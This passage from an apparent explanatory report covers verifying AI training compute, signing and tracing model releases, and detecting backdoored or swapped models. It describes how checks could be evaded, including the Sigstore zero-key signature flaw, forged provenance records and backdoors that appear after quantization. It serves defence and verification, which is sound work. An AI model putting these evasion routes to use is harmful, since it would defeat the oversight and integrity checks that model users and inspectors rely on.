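Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making training deterministic, an overhead they measured on a much smaller model. They expect hashing to add 0.5–1.5%. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. Nobody has built the complete system, so both the overhead and the timetable are projections.

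Producing the proofs would take additional computing power. By their figures, proving one sampled step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. They still expect all the proofs for a run to use only a fraction of a percent of the training budget, because the auditor would challenge very little of the run.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out:

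- **Mixture-of-experts models**, such as DeepSeek-V4, because the trainer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove them.
- **Reinforcement learning**, because the model generates its own training data during the run.
- **Training across several data centres**, because different organisations may control the connections.
- **Traffic inside each machine**, because the taps cannot see what its GPUs send each other.

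Two of the unsolved problems could undermine the approach even for dense models. First, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in ordinary GPU arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this the riskiest part of the plan and suggest starting with a one-million-parameter model. Second, the taps need a stable rule for matching the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model, and today's communication software does not provide one.

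Hardware faults would complicate the results too, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size.

### Checks between rival countries

Governments could use such evidence to enforce limits on training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it relies on companies to report the figure. Sampling works better for enforcing such limits than for finding backdoors, because a company that greatly exceeds a limit has to hide a lot of computation.

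Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare a possible AI treaty with earlier arms agreements. Inspectors check compliance with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification system since it took effect in 1975.

Rival countries would have particular trouble trusting attested chips, because a government might compel a manufacturer to help it cheat. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Taps record hashes of the data, and the inspected country keeps the data itself. Inspectors later pick random samples, and computers in a sealed facility inside that country replay them. The inspectors learn only the results that both sides agreed to disclose.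 Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the sealed facility once the technology matures.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the connections between a data centre and the outside world. An optical splitter gives the data centre's operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they get only hashes. The tap also rewrites parts of the network traffic that could carry hidden messages. It is meant to stop a country from secretly moving the results of an undeclared run out of the building, but it would not prevent the run itself. The tap is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

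Taps can monitor only the data centres that inspectors know about. Electricity use and network activity might reveal others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training.

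## Signing and tracing model updates

After a trainer releases a model, companies often fine-tune it, shrink it, convert it to other file formats and replace it with newer versions. Each change produces files with new hashes, which the original trainer's signature does not cover.

Suppose a company adapts an open model to answer questions about tax. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and merges it into the base model. It then quantizes the result, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, and converts it to a format that runs on laptops. Finally, it uploads the files to a model hub, a website for sharing models. Ideally, each step would leave something for the next party to check:

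| Step | What the company signs or records | What the next party checks |
|---|---|---|
| Download the base model | The base model's hash | The expected developer signed it |
| Train the adapter | Hashes of the base model, data, code, settings and adapter | A replay of the training gives the same adapter |
| Merge | Hashes of the base model, adapter, merging program and result | Repeating the merge gives the same hash |
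| Quantize and convert | Hashes of the merged model, programs, settings and result | Repeating the conversion gives the same hash |
| Publish | A signature on the final files and an entry in a public log | The signature, the files and the log entry agree |
| Replace the model later | A signed, dated statement of the current version | The statement is recent and the version is not older than the last one |

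Today's model-signing tools mainly cover publication.

### How model signing works

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash cannot establish that the file was ever the right one. It also does not help with an update, because the new version has a new hash, so the user needs evidence that the new files came from the same developer.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the whole list, or manifest:

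```
config.json       5e20…
tokenizer.json    b91c…
weights-1         07fa…
weights-2         d36b…
signature over the whole list
```

A single signature covers all of the model's files. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. The signature is in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.

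A developer can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models too. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses keys that last about ten minutes:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a login token.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the token.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the account for about ten minutes.
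4. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key.
5. The user checks the file hashes, the signature, the account named in the certificate and the time of signing.

Anyone with an account can produce a valid signature, so the user has to know which account to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

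The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. It uses its own certificate instead of a Sigstore account. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate, all from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, so users would be safer getting the certificate once and comparing it with a copy from elsewhere.

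The example in those instructions is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 labeled as a fix for tool calling. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not how Meta trained the model or what the fix changed.

Other companies are more tentative. IBM calls its model signing experimental, and Red Hat's *Release Notes* list the feature as a technology preview. Sigstore's free signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labeled "alpha". Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could check signatures at upload, but describes this as a possible use of the software, not an existing service.

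### When accounts or cryptography fail

A signature tied to an account is only as secure as the account. npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, lets developers authorize a GitHub repository to publish their package. npm identified the repository by name, so if the owner abandoned that name, someone else could claim it. This flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages to takeover, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). GitHub has since fixed it.

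Sigstore itself had a flaw that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into a permanent ability to sign. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (2026) traces it to the way Sigstore handled a common signature method, Ed25519. In that method, a signature consists of two values, R and s, and is valid for a message m if

s·B = R + H(R, A, m)·A

Here A is the signer's public key, B is a fixed public value and H is a hash function. A, B and R are points on a curve, with their own rule for addition. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero under this rule. With that key, the last term disappears and the message no longer affects the check, so one signature is valid for every file.

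The attacker could also get around the ten-minute limit, because Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature, not the file. An attacker could get one timestamp while the certificate was valid and reuse it with any later file. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, 2026, and Sigstore's developers fixed it the same day.

A more general threat emerged in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms, according to *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026), so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect model signatures. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Developers may need to re-sign older models with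 an algorithm from those standards.

### How a public log reveals a secret version

A developer could give one customer a backdoored version of a model. The developer's signature on it would be valid, and the customer would have no other copy to compare it with.

A public log makes this harder to hide. Sigstore's log is a Merkle tree to which its operator should only add entries. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log, and that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. If the customer's software rejects any model that is not in the log, the developer has to record the special version where other people can see it:

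```
entry 5102   version 7   7bc9…   models@example.com
entry 5340   version 7   e015…   models@example.com
```

Anyone who reads the log can then ask why version 7 has two hashes. There may be an innocent reason, such as separate files for different chips, and the log does not record who received each file. The log in this example includes version numbers, but others may not. The developer should therefore publish a list of official versions and their hashes, so that others can spot any log entry that is not on the list.

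Someone also has to watch the log. Developers can use Sigstore's monitoring program to look for signatures made in their name. This can reveal a rogue employee or a stolen account, but a developer who deliberately made a secret version will not report it, so customers or independent researchers have to watch the log as well.

A dishonest log operator could show a targeted customer a different log from the one everyone else sees. The customer's software can detect this by comparing the log's root hash with roots that independent observers have seen and signed.

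### Provenance and bills of materials

Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's hash, claims about the process and inputs that produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and users must decide whether to trust that identity.

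in-toto is a standard format for such statements, which links a claim to a file's hash. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of guidelines for securing the process that produces software. Its build provenance names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the file. Version 1.2 of SLSA added guidelines for protecting the source code itself.

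The reliability of a provenance record depends on who writes it. A trainer who writes their own can name a clean dataset and train on another. If an independent build service writes it, the trainer cannot easily falsify it, but users have to trust the service. This arrangement suits ordinary software compiled on GitHub's machines, but a company that trains models on its own cluster usually controls the machines that would write the record.

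Some records also contain less than users might expect. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, found that the record for a recent release of pip, Python's standard installer, identified who published the file but not how they built it. Nesbitt adds that in the 2024 attack on ultralytics, the attackers used a stolen token to upload a later batch of releases without provenance. A rule requiring provenance would have blocked that batch but not the first releases, whose records were valid.

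An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets, base model, software and licences. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) showed that a computer cluster can read this list automatically before running a model. The cluster refused one model because of its licence, even though the model's signature was valid. But the check relies on the producer to fill in the list honestly, because nothing in the list reveals that a dataset has been left out.

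Developers also have to decide whether the model's signature should cover these other documents. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the model-signing project's GitHub page, the developer ralphbean argues that it should not. People may want to add security scan results months after a release, and changing a signed file would invalidate the signature. With separate signatures, however, someone could delete an unfavourable document without affecting the model's signature. Users therefore need their own rules about which documents must be present and who must have signed them.

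### A record that links every step

The tax company can use the same kinds of statement to link its changes. Each line of this record gives the hashes of a step's inputs and result:

```
train:    base 3f1a + data 9b02 + code 51de + settings c77e  →  adapter a840
merge:    base 3f1a + adapter a840 + code 0d93 + settings 1b6c  →  merged 62fe
convert:  merged 62fe + code 8e15 + settings d402  →  release 7bc9
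```

A real record would use full hashes and carry the company's signature. If the data is private, the company can publish a commitment to it instead of an ordinary hash.

The user first checks that the base model's developer signed the model whose hash is 3f1a, and that the downloaded files have the hash 7bc9. They then check that each step starts from an earlier result. If the conversion started from a model with hash 90cc, for example, the record would be missing a step between merging and conversion.

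These checks take seconds but do not prove that the company carried out the steps. An employee could edit the merged model before quantizing it and write a record whose hashes all match. Someone would have to repeat the steps to detect the edit.

### Repeating merges and conversions

Repeating a model's training may require private data and expensive GPUs. Merging, quantizing and converting a model take far less computing power, so recipients can reasonably demand that repeating these steps produce an identical file. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format is about 16 GB, and simple quantization only has to process each weight once.

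In one simple method, the program divides a group of weights by a common scale and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. With a scale of 0.5:

```
original weight:     3.5   −1.5   1.25      0.2
divided by scale:    7     −3     2.5       0.4
stored number:       7     −3     2 or 3    0
```

The third weight shows why the program's exact rules matter. One common rule rounds 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, and another rounds it up to 3, so two honest people who use different rules will get different files.

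Whether an exact match is realistic depends on the operation:

- **Changing the file format** mostly copies numbers. It should be exactly repeatable if the program writes them in a fixed order and leaves out details such as the date.
- **Simple quantization** handles each small group of weights separately. It should give the same result on any machine if the program fixes the formula for the scale, the number format and the rounding rule.
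- **Quantization with sample text** is harder to repeat. Methods such as GPTQ run text through the model to decide how to round its weights. The recipient needs the same text, and differences between GPUs can change the result.
- **Merging an adapter** involves matrix multiplication and addition, so the company has to fix the number format and the order of operations.

Because of rounding, merging two adapters one at a time can also give different weights from merging them together.

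These expectations follow from the arithmetic, but a particular program may behave differently. Before promising an exact match, a company should convert the same model on two different machines and compare the hashes. It should also publish the program's exact version, because a later release may change a rounding rule.

If a method cannot be repeated exactly, a recipient could check that every stored weight is close to the original, but an attacker could then choose how to round billions of weights.

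Recipients need the base model and the adapter to repeat the conversion, so they can't do this check if a company releases only the quantized file. Most users will not want to download the larger files, but a hub could repeat the conversion for them and sign a statement that the hashes matched.

An exact match shows that nobody altered the model between the adapter and the final file. Any remaining tampering must be in the base model, the adapter or the conversion programs. Repeating the conversion would also reproduce any backdoor that the base model's trainer designed to appear only after rounding. To check the adapter, an auditor can replay its training or ask for a cryptographic proof.

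### Making sure users get the current version

A model's signature remains valid after its developer discovers a serious fault. An attacker who controls a download server can therefore offer a version with a known backdoor after the developer has replaced it. The attacker can also withhold the update. The instructions from IBM and NVIDIA explain how to check a signature but not how to check that a version is current.

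The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, addresses both attacks. It divides the signing between four roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** lists the valid keys for every role. Several people hold its keys and keep them offline.
- **Targets** lists the approved files and their hashes.
- **Snapshot** gives the current version number of each list, so that an attacker cannot combine old lists with new ones.
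- **Timestamp** identifies the latest snapshot and expires quickly, often within days.

The user's software stores the highest version numbers it has received and rejects lower ones, so it will not accept an old list that lists version 6 as current. If an attacker withholds updates, the timestamp expires and the software warns the user that the model may be out of date, though it cannot determine whether the cause is an attack or a broken server. A new user's software has no earlier version number to compare, so the expiry date is especially important for new users.

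The timestamp key has to stay on an online server because the server signs new statements often. An attacker who steals that key can make an old snapshot look recent for a while but cannot approve a malicious model.

TUF can require several signatures for the most important roles. If three of five keyholders must sign and each key has a 5% chance of theft, an attacker has about a 0.1% chance of stealing enough keys. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they were not in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM. Keyholders should therefore keep their keys on unconnected devices.

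Sigstore already uses TUF to distribute the keys users need to check its certificates, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. A model hub could also use TUF to distribute the models themselves.

### Models that users reach only through an interface

Many companies let users query a model over the internet but never give them the model file. Balan and colleagues point out that these users cannot tell which version they are using, and that a company could save money by running a cheaper model than the one its users paid for. It could also give one customer a version with a backdoor.

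Publishing a hash or a log entry for each model version does not show which version produced a particular answer. Comparing answers over time is an unreliable way to detect a model update, because an unchanged model's answers can vary with the server's load. Answers can also change because the company changed its hidden instructions or safety filters, not the weights.

Balan and colleagues suggest that the company publish a commitment to the model and provide a zero-knowledge proof that each answer came from it. Such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. An attested chip could instead report the hash of the weights it loaded, but users would have to trust the chip's maker and the software that computes the hash.

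A cheaper option is for the company to sign a receipt with every answer. The receipt would include hashes of the question, the answer, the model and the hidden instructions, along with any random seed. The company could still lie, but the customer would have a signed claim to test later. An auditor with access to the model that matches the hash could rerun the question and compare the answers.

An exact comparison requires the company to generate text deterministically and to include the batch size in the receipt if it affects the result. The auditor should also let customers choose some of the answers to check, because a random sample of everyone's answers would probably miss an altered model that only one customer received.
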